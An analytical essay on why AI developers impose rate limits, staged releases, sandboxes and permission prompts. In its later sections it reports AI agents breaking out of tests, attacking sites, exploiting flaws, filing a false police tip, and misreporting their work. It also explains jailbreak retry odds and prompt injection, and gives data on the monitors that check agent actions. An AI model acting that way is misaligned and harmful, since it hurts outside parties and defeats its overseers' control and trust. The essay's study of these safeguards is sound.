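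Anthropic also had commercial reasons to cap use rather than raise its price. A higher price would fall on every subscriber, including the large majority who use little and are probably profitable, and some of them would leave, while a cap falls on the few who use most. A cap is also easier to adjust. Anthropic changed its limits for particular hours and then changed them back within two months, which would have been hard to do with a monthly price. Heim says OpenAI had more compute, which helped it offer more use for the money, so a price rise at Anthropic would have sent programmers to Codex.

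Rationing applies mostly to discounted tokens, since the companies also sell tokens at full price to customers who will pay it. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. On SemiAnalysis's figures, a subscriber who uses the whole $200 plan pays 2.5 cents for each dollar's worth of tokens up to the cap, and a full dollar after it. Under OpenAI's rate card, customers can likewise spend credits to go beyond some of its limits.

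Developers can also save compute in ways that published caps often don't show and subscribers are less likely to notice. According to Heim, ChatGPT by default selects which questions need a large model, and Anthropic made the smaller Sonnet its default. Scientific American adds that Anthropic lowered a default setting for how Claude thinks and stopped outside tools such as OpenClaw from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI went further and began closing its video generator, Sora, as developers' use of Codex surged. The pressure to save compute is likely to continue, since the cost per token has not fallen as fast as token use has risen, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*.

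### OpenAI's capacity limits

Most of the reasons OpenAI gives for its caps in its documentation concern the load on its servers. When it gave ChatGPT subscribers access to GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it expected to be severely short of capacity and would adjust the cap according to demand. The cap was soon 25 messages every three hours, and OpenAI doubled it to 50 in July.

In March 2025 a new image generator in ChatGPT became so popular that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company's chips were "melting". OpenAI introduced temporary limits while it made the generator more efficient. The limits capped how many images people could make each day, so they did not address worries about what the generator might produce, such as fake photographs or imitations of living artists.

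Altman told reporters that August that OpenAI had better models than the ones it was offering but lacked the capacity to release them. If that is right, a chip shortage can keep a whole model from the public, and outsiders could easily mistake the delay for caution. Altman had an interest in saying this, because he was arguing at the time for enormous spending on data centres and a chip shortage supported his case. Still, he did not call the delay a safety measure, as a company that wanted credit for restraint would have done.

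### Bing Chat's limit on long conversations

Microsoft's cap on conversations with its Bing chatbot is the best example of one with a different origin. Microsoft released the chatbot inside its search engine to a first group of users in February 2023. Within days, people were publishing long conversations in which it became hostile or strange. In the most famous, it told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and on 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and its answer as a turn.

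Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit to address the model's behaviour, which had drawn a run of bad publicity. The rule limited how far a single conversation could drift but hardly restricted total use, because a user could start a new one at once. Users could not pay to get round it. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns and 60 a day, and by June it allowed 30 turns and 300 a day. These gradual increases are what one would expect if Microsoft was checking whether the problem came back.

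Saving computing power may still have been one reason for the limits. A chatbot has to take account of the conversation so far to write each reply. If every turn adds the same amount of text and the system processes all of it afresh each time, a single conversation of 50 turns requires processing 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 50 = 1,275 units of text, while ten conversations of five turns require 10 × 15 = 150. The rule could therefore have cut that part of the work by almost 90%, though by less if the system stored its earlier work or dropped old text. Confusion in long conversations does not easily explain the daily limit either, because every new conversation started clean. The daily limit may have been meant to control load, or to keep one person from spending all day trying to provoke the chatbot.

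The timing makes compute an unlikely reason for the five-turn rule, but it does not show whether Microsoft was protecting its users or its reputation. A chatbot that declares its love to a journalist embarrasses the company and might harm a lonelier user, so Microsoft would have had reason to act on either account. The episode shows that a company may cap use because of how a model behaves, and that such a cap is likely to target the misbehaviour.

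### When a rate limit hinders misuse

A rate limit can hinder misuse that requires many requests, such as spam, mass phishing or distillation. It does little to prevent misuse that requires only one good answer, such as getting instructions for making a poison.

The commercial caps are very loose even as a limit on spam, and a cap low enough to interrupt a programmer's work may hardly affect a spammer. Suppose tokens cost $20 per million and a spam message takes 200 of them. The $8,000 of tokens in a $200 plan would then amount to 400 million tokens, enough for two million messages a month.

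Trial and error is another kind of misuse that needs volume. Someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may rephrase a forbidden request hundreds of times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A cap of 20 requests a day reduces the chance on any one day to 2%. But the attacker can still make 1,000 attempts in 50 days, or in one day with 50 accounts. The cap delays the attack, which helps only if the developer uses the time to detect it.

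To stop this attacker, a developer would do better to count suspicious requests than all requests. If it suspended an account for review after its filters flagged three attempts, the chance of success would fall to about 0.3%, and a programmer with a large but innocent project would never reach the limit. The filters would have to recognise the attempts, and they would sometimes flag innocent requests. The developer would also have to count each person's flagged requests across accounts, which requires some identity check and a ban on reselling. Anthropic's 2025 complaint about shared accounts concerned performance, but this limit would need the same rule.

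The developer would set such a limit according to how dangerous the ability is. A model that can find software flaws, for example, might have a strict limit on attempts to attack live systems and a generous limit on everything else. Security researchers would need an exemption because most of their requests look suspicious, and the developer would have to base it on who they are and what they are testing, not on how much they can pay.

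## Waitlists and staged releases

A rate limit restricts customers who already have access to a model, while a waitlist or staged release lets the developer decide when they get access. The rival test and the cost test are the most useful here, because such a delay can end soon after a competitor's release and the developer may lose sales until then.

### GPT-2's four releases

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes. The larger ones generally wrote more reliably, so OpenAI published the smallest first and the others over the next nine months.

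| Release (2019) | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for text from the largest model |

OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media, according to its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delayed release as an attempt to gain time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

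Compute cost explains very little of GPT-2's staged release, since OpenAI could have posted the weights of all four sizes on the same day at little expense.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

OpenAI gave four academic partners access to the larger models or their output. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and asked people whether they found them credible. They then repeated the study without picking the best samples, since a propagandist producing text in bulk would not pick them either. The average credibility score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the largest. When OpenAI released the largest model in November, it cited the small increase in credibility over the 774-million model as a reason.

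Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies further trained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing, from white supremacist to jihadist, and found it could produce consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest GPT-2 model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better.

The standard is this high because people write most of the text a detector has to check. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts come from GPT-2 and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it flags 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 human-written ones, so only 16% of the flagged posts come from the model. With 99.9% accuracy, the share would be 91%.

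OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or working attempts. The talk had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to the media attention that followed the announcement. They concede that this monitoring was unlikely to detect governments or sophisticated criminals. The lack of visible misuse was therefore fair evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about anyone more capable.

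OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, might change its plan to release the largest one. One would expect a developer motivated by safety to set such conditions. But it is unclear how bad a finding would have had to be to change the plan, since OpenAI went ahead despite the propaganda result and the weak detector. OpenAI had also chosen the partners and negotiated the terms of their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

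### Replications and the charge of publicity-seeking

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published their own replication later that month, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI therefore delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months rather than nine.

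OpenAI had little reason to wait any longer if its only aim was to keep the ability away from spammers. Solaiman and colleagues themselves wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results. OpenAI still waited until November, although larger models than GPT-2 had come out since August. It said it wanted to give other developers a "test case" of a complete staged release, so the last ten weeks or so were mostly a demonstration. The wait is also evidence against a purely competitive motive, because OpenAI didn't rush to match the models others had published.

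Many researchers had thought from the beginning that the caution was a publicity stunt. OpenAI had let journalists try the model before the announcement, and newspapers wrote about an AI that might be too dangerous to release. Critics complained that OpenAI was exaggerating an ordinary advance and making it hard for academics to check the results. OpenAI replied that the decision was an experiment. It had admitted in the original announcement that it was not sure the decision was right and that other groups could reproduce the model, but argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish.

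The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity explains its announcement better than it explains the nine months that followed. The headlines had come by the end of February. OpenAI got much less attention for negotiating legal agreements with universities and reading extremist forums, and it eventually gave the model away. Some other developers also adopted staged releases, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington for their text generator, GROVER.

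The cost test is inconclusive, however. OpenAI had no product on sale in 2019, so holding back the weights lost it goodwill among researchers but almost no revenue. Attention was also valuable to a laboratory about to seek large investments, and Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI that July. The delay was therefore weak evidence of concern about safety, because a laboratory indifferent to safety could have made the same choice. Most likely, OpenAI was sincerely trying out a procedure on a model that posed modest danger, and did not mind the publicity.

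### When a competitor moves first

Solaiman and colleagues observed that the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what other laboratories publish. This dependence mattered much more once developers had products to sell. Four well-known delays ended within four months of a competitor's release.

| Model | When the developer limited access | Competing release | When it widened access | Gap |
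|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | June 2020 | Jurassic-1, August 2021 | November 2021 | 14 weeks |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | September 2022 | 5 weeks |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | March 2023, as Bard | 16 weeks |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | March 2023 | 15 weeks |

Part of this pattern could be coincidence. AI companies release models so often that almost any date comes soon after somebody's launch. If comparable releases arrive at random, on average once every *m* months, the chance that at least one occurred in the *t* months before a given date is:

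*1 − e^(−t/m)*

With one comparable release every six months, a randomly chosen date has a 49% chance of falling within four months of one and about a 17% chance of falling within five weeks. The timing is therefore fairly good evidence for DALL-E 2 but poor evidence for the others, unless something besides the date connects the two events.

### OpenAI's waitlists for GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

OpenAI ended the waitlist for its GPT-3 API on 18 November 2021, after 17 months, and said that progress on safeguards had made this possible. Customers already had an alternative in Jurassic-1, a model of about the same size as GPT-3 that the Israeli company AI21 Labs had opened to anyone who signed up.

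OpenAI had made progress on safety. It offered developers a free filter for unsafe text and had trained versions of GPT-3 to follow instructions. In tests OpenAI published the following January, these versions produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than the original when asked to be respectful. But customers had been trying the instruction-following versions for most of 2021, so the improvement doesn't explain why the waitlist ended in November rather than June.

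After the waitlist ended, developers could experiment at once, but OpenAI still reviewed their applications before they went live. It dropped that review in March 2023, saying that its automated monitoring had improved. A developer that was learning which uses were dangerous would likely move from a queue for everyone to a check on particular uses, but so would a company that wanted more customers and still feared embarrassment. Outsiders can't say how much revenue OpenAI gave up during the 17-month waitlist without knowing how many chips it had to spare.

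DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, had a shorter wait. OpenAI announced it in April 2022 and at first admitted a small number of users. In July it began inviting a million people from the waitlist and charging for images beyond a free allowance. Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator, came out on 22 August with weights that anyone could download. OpenAI dropped its waitlist on 28 September.

Stability AI also planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages. It first offered the model on its servers and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that sharing a model with more partners raises the risk of a leak. If each partner independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four partners and 87% with 200. A developer mostly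 avoids this risk by keeping the weights on its own servers during the early stages, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2.

OpenAI again credited better safeguards when it opened DALL-E 2 to everyone. It said it had strengthened the filters that reject requests for sexual and violent images and had built new ways to detect misuse. OpenAI was already widening access before Stable Diffusion appeared, having invited the million users a month earlier, so the competitor may have affected the timing of the full release more than the decision to make it. Private messages later filed in court show that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about Stability AI that autumn.

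A reaction to Stable Diffusion would also be consistent with a safety motive. Anyone with a good graphics card could now make the images that OpenAI's filters blocked, so the DALL-E 2 waitlist protected the public much less than it had in July. But OpenAI kept its filters when it dropped the waitlist, even though removing them would have matched Stable Diffusion more closely and probably pleased some customers. The filters therefore look more like a safeguard (or protection for OpenAI's reputation) than the waitlist does. Capacity may have mattered as well, since OpenAI ran every request on its own chips, though after July it could charge its heavier users.

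### Google and Anthropic before and after ChatGPT

Google introduced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021. It first gave the public access in August 2022, when it let small groups try a few narrow demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. According to CNBC, Google's executives said at a staff meeting two weeks later that the company ran more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and on 21 March it opened a waitlist for the public in the United States and Britain. It dropped the waitlist in May.

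Here the evidence for a competitive motive is much stronger than the 16-week gap alone would provide. The CSET brief described Google's "green lane" for faster releases. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled an assessment that it was not ready. The manager said she had reported the risks to senior executives, who approved a limited experiment. Google added some protections, such as labelling Bard an experiment and limiting conversation length, but the staff's objections suggest it raised its tolerance for risk more than it improved the model.

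ChatGPT's existence was also a weaker excuse for Google than Stable Diffusion was for OpenAI. The main danger Google had talked about was a chatbot giving false or offensive answers under the name of a company people trusted for facts. False answers from Google were no less harmful just because people could also get them from ChatGPT, so a developer concerned only with that danger would have had little reason to hurry.

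Google's earlier caution may have had several causes. It had reason to fear for its reputation. After a Bard advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. A chatbot might also have drawn people away from the search pages where Google sells advertising. Compute was another factor. Google chose a smaller version of LaMDA for Bard, which it said needed much less computing power and would therefore let more people use it.

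Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022. It kept Claude for safety research and trials with a few companies before releasing it on 14 March 2023. Anthropic said that month that it had held Claude back to avoid speeding up progress in AI abilities, and was releasing it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

In this case, the stated reason was the competitor's release. A developer worried about starting a race can consistently hold its model back until somebody else starts one, but a developer worried about losing the race would release at the same time. Anthropic's safeguards had also improved in the interval. In December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. But its explanation for the timing did not depend on that improvement,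 and better safeguards would not have addressed a worry about speeding up the race.

The cost test is more helpful, but it is easy to misapply because it depends on the loss Anthropic expected from its delay at the time, not the loss apparent in hindsight. In mid-2022 almost nobody expected a chatbot to grow as fast as ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million users in two months. Even OpenAI presented it as a research preview. If Anthropic had thought a chatbot had a 5% chance of earning $1 billion, it would have expected to lose $50 million by waiting. That would still have been a large sum for a company little more than a year old, and it makes the delay better evidence of a safety motive than OpenAI's handling of GPT-2.

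### GPT-6 Astra's one-day first stage

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, initially to selected business customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. Anthropic had also limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations earlier in the year. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* that Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitGym, a difficult hacking test on which its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5%.

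OpenAI gave both safety and capacity as reasons for limiting access to GPT-6 Astra. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, the company had already postponed the launch to add safeguards after two of its other models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July. A spokesperson told Forlini that the limited release would also let the company increase its compute, because Astra was "a very large model". Eight days later, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published in the same magazine, mentioned only compute, so someone who read just that article would not learn that safety was also a reason.

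The first stage was very short. Business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans began to get Astra the next day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI could not have learned much about misuse from Daybreak customers, or added many chips, in a day.

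OpenAI's lasting safeguard was to restrict what most customers could do with Astra. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026), the version for ordinary subscribers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks and is harder to trick into ignoring its rules than GPT-5.6 Sol was. On the scope test, these refusals fit a safety motive, since they apply to dangerous requests and a more expensive subscription doesn't remove them. The order in which subscribers got access fits that motive less well, because someone who pays $200 a month is no less likely to be a criminal than someone who pays $20. There are, however, fewer $200 subscribers, and each brings in more money.

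Capacity soon became a problem, and on 10 September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to the $200 plan, which it said put the most strain on its systems. Existing subscribers kept their access. According to 鲍's Chinese news report, *需求过大，OpenAI宣布暂停200美元Pro 20X新增订阅，已订用户不受影响*, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of product, had earlier told users not to worry because the company had enough compute. He now admitted underestimating demand for Astra. OpenAI had paused sign-ups for the same reason in November 2023, and it did not describe either pause as a safety measure.

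The pause confirms that OpenAI was short of chips a week after the launch. It is weaker evidence that a shortage caused the first-day limit, because OpenAI would probably not have opened Astra to its heaviest users the next day if it had known how tight capacity would become.

### The release OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, it confirmed that it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. According to the *Journal*, as summarised in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model had been more deceptive in tests than GPT-6 Astra.

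News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. Beaumont's Associated Press story, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), called it a delay. NPR also carried the story, as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Stanciuc writes that OpenAI would work on making its next models safer instead of shipping this one. OpenAI's next release, on 17 November, was GPT-6.2, so "cancellation" seems the better word.

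OpenAI did not give capacity as a reason, and the faults it described are unrelated to the cost of running the model. They do matter for liability and sales. OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government health portal in June and attacked Hugging Face in July, and a customer whose agent did something similar might well sue. Businesses also don't want to pay for an agent that misreports its work. Even a company with no interest in public safety could therefore have had good reason to reject GPT-6.1.

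The timing was also convenient for OpenAI, which confirmed its decision the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over the misuse of its models. But OpenAI had paused training its most advanced models the week before, and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice than postponing a launch if it delays every later model, so the pause makes the safety explanation for GPT-6.1 more credible.

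OpenAI probably lost less by abandoning the release than it appears. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and GPT-6.2 arrived 50 days after the announcement. OpenAI had also been turning away $200 subscribers only weeks earlier, so it might have struggled to serve the extra customers a better model attracted. According to OpenAI's figures in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If OpenAI already knew in September that such a model was coming, it gave up even less by skipping GPT-6.1.

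OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception, where readers can start checking whether the company corrected one of the faults reported in GPT-6.1. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API on the same day, without giving security customers access first, although Rojas reports that the model's cybersecurity abilities had improved. Perhaps OpenAI trusted its safeguards more after using them with GPT-6 Astra for almost 11 weeks. The cheaper model would also have put less strain on OpenAI's chips, which suggests that the company staged the September release at least partly because of limited capacity.

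## Sandbox defaults, permission prompts and legal liability

A coding agent may stop halfway through a job even when the customer has paid for access and stayed under the rate limit. These agents often work on the customer's own computer, where they could delete files or send private data to a stranger, so developers ship them with limits already on. Some limits are technical barriers, and others are permission prompts, where the agent asks a person before it acts. Critics may suspect that prompts, unlike rate limits, are partly meant to make the person who clicks "approve" share the blame.

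### What agents may do out of the box

OpenAI's Codex has no network access by default. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026), the operating system keeps Codex in a sandbox where it can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. It must ask before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network. In a folder without version control (a record of past edits that lets a programmer undo mistakes), OpenAI recommends read-only access. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI has since removed an old shortcut for running Codex without prompts.

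Claude Code used to ask for approval much more often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how it could at first read files freely but needed approval to change one or run almost any command. In August 2026 Anthropic began moving users to *auto mode*, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic lists dozens of actions the classifier blocks, such as downloading a program and immediately running it, sending sensitive data to outsiders, or deleting cloud storage in bulk. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

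| Default setting | Codex, June 2026 | Claude Code, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing files | Free in the project folder; asks elsewhere | Mostly free in the project folder; classifier reviews the rest |
| Network | Off; asks before using it | Available; classifier allows read-only requests and reviews others |
| Web pages | Stored copies from OpenAI's index | Live pages, mostly summarised by a separate model call |
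| Operating-system sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Reviewer of risky actions | The user, who can hand over to an automatic reviewer | The classifier, unless the user chooses manual approval |
| Sessions in the developer's cloud | Offline after setup | Limited list of sites |

OpenAI therefore relies mainly on a sandbox, and Anthropic on a judgment about each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a reason of convenience, calling sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because the user has to configure it for each new capability. As of May 2026, if a user had turned on the sandbox and it failed to start, Claude Code by default showed a warning and ran the commands without it.

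Agents that browse the web have similar checks. Codex needs approval before its browser opens a new site, and OpenAI lets the automatic reviewer grant that approval. When Codex operates other programs on the user's screen, the user still has to approve each one. Anthropic's classifier blocks browser actions that could send a page's contents or the user's login details to another site.

### Prompt injection

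Both companies emphasise the hazard of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to install a software library, and the library's manual contains an instruction for AI agents to send the computer's passwords to a certain address. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the passwords without having to break into the computer.

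Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with network access can send out any secret it can read, and an agent that can write anywhere can alter the system to regain network access. If the sandbox restricts both, the agent may still obey hostile instructions in text it reads, but it can do much less damage. OpenAI uses stored web pages to reduce the same risk, because an attacker can change a live page at any moment, but it tells users to distrust stored pages too.

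The scope test suggests that safety is the motive for these defaults, because they apply to dangerous actions and customers can't buy a plan that removes them, though anyone can turn most of them off for free. Shortage of compute is a poor explanation. Prompts save tokens, because an agent uses none while it waits for an answer, but Anthropic dropped its default prompts in August 2026, the same month it warned subscribers that capacity might be tight.

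### What the prompts prevented

Anthropic justified dropping permission prompts by saying that people had stopped reading them. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits among OpenAI's own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with the word "python", which permits almost anything. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts.

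Anthropic then measured how much protection the prompts gave. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% once they had seen 50 prompts.

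The classifier would have let through only six of the commands that testers stopped. Keeping the human prompt as a second check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have kept all those interruptions.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers who were. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the answer, since it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. A classifier can catch most dangerous commands by blocking too much, so its false alarm rate matters too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, and it stopped 90.3% of the harmful actions in an artificial test of overeager agents.

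In an illustrative example of OpenAI's system from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of every 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The reviewer checks the other 720 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to carry on after four of those denials and stops to ask the user after the other three.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with all the checks off, so the models themselves resisted nearly every attack, and the test is weak evidence about auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that checking each action prevents harm. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction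 of about 70%. The test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly afterwards.

### Who takes the blame

A permission prompt that stops one dangerous command in seven may still be useful to a company's lawyers. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the human operator, who protects the technology and its maker by absorbing blame, to the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which investigators and the press put much of the blame on operators who had been working with misleading instruments.

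A later example is the Uber self-driving test car that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in March 2018 while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided a year later that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been careless, but her job was to watch a machine that rarely required her to intervene, and people do that badly. Someone who approves dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon is in much the same position.

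In a civil case, blame affects how much each side pays. Suppose an agent destroys data worth $100,000, and a court finds the user 60% at fault for approving the command. The vendor then owes $40,000, and its terms of service may reduce that amount much further. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For a customer who had paid $200 a month all year, the cap was $2,400. Anthropic's consumer terms had a similar cap and an instruction not to rely on Claude's actions without checking them. A cap like these, if a court enforces it, protects the vendor far more than the user's approval does.

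The user's click on a permission prompt matters more when the agent harms an outsider. Someone whose database was wiped by a stranger's agent never agreed to any terms, so the liability cap doesn't apply, and the vendor would want to argue that the user who gave permission is responsible. The vendors' documentation would help with that argument. The setting that turns off Claude Code's prompts has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic tells users in its sandbox guide, "You are responsible for ensuring that only trusted domains are allowed". Anthropic also tells anyone who skips the prompts to run Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, but leaves them to set one up.

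Liability explains the contracts and warnings much better than it explains the prompts. If the main purpose of the prompts had been to shift blame, Anthropic would have been foolish to remove them, because in auto mode its own classifier, rather than the user, allows any harmful command that gets through. Anthropic also published evidence that people miss most dangerous commands, which will make it harder for any vendor to argue in court that a prompt was adequate protection.

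One exception in Claude Code's settings is tied to a law. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in manual mode, though their staff can switch to auto mode. If auto mode is safer, as Anthropic maintains, safety is unlikely to be the reason for this default. Anthropic may think these organisations need a named person to account for each action. It may also have a privacy reason, since the auto mode classifier has to read part of each session.

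### The developers' own systems

Both companies confine the agents their own staff use, where there is no customer to blame. OpenAI (2026) says that its employees cannot turn off the Codex sandbox, although customers can. Internally, it lets Codex reach only expected sites without approval and blocks some sites entirely. Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own programmers. It says the classifier has stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site and from shutting down hundreds of chips that were training models. Both companies could lose their own code and computing time in such accidents, so restricting their own staff's agents suggests that they do expect these limits to prevent harm.

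Anthropic took a stricter measure after finding that Claude had misused real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it was confident that it could control its agents. Anthropic found the misuse in a review that it began in July and disclosed it in October 2026. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that agents had exploited software flaws, got into databases without paying the fees, and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing.

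Nobody outside Anthropic had approved those actions, so the suspension can't have been a way of shifting blame to users. Anthropic may still have feared being liable itself, since it was operating the agents and unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime in the United States. However, the damage seems to have been small, and Anthropic had also found a safety problem in the model while investigating earlier break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

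The suspension made Anthropic's tests somewhat less realistic but didn't reduce its sales, because customers' agents kept their live access. On 22 October, less than two weeks after the disclosure, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The difference may be justified, since a customer's agent usually has a user nearby and a classifier checking it. But because Anthropic kept live access where it earned money, the suspension is only moderate evidence of how much revenue the company would sacrifice for safety.

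### Restrictions that followed lawsuits and regulators

The law is easier to see at work in consumer chatbots and image tools, where the dates of lawsuits and official orders are public.

| Company | Legal event | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Florida wrongful-death suit, 22 October 2024 | Stricter content limits for minors, 22 October 2024 |
| Character.AI | Texas families' suit, 9 December 2024 | Separate model for under-18s, announced 12 December 2024 |
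| Character.AI | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, 11 September 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s, announced 29 October and due by 25 November 2025 |
| OpenAI | Raine wrongful-death suit, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls in ChatGPT, 29 September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Italian privacy regulator's order, announced 31 March 2023 | ChatGPT blocked in Italy, 31 March to 28 April 2023 |
| Google | Irish privacy regulator's objection, 13 June 2023 | Bard's launch in the European Union put off until 13 July 2023 |
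| X | British regulator's investigation of Grok, 12 January 2026 | Sexualised edits of real people blocked where illegal, 14 January 2026 |

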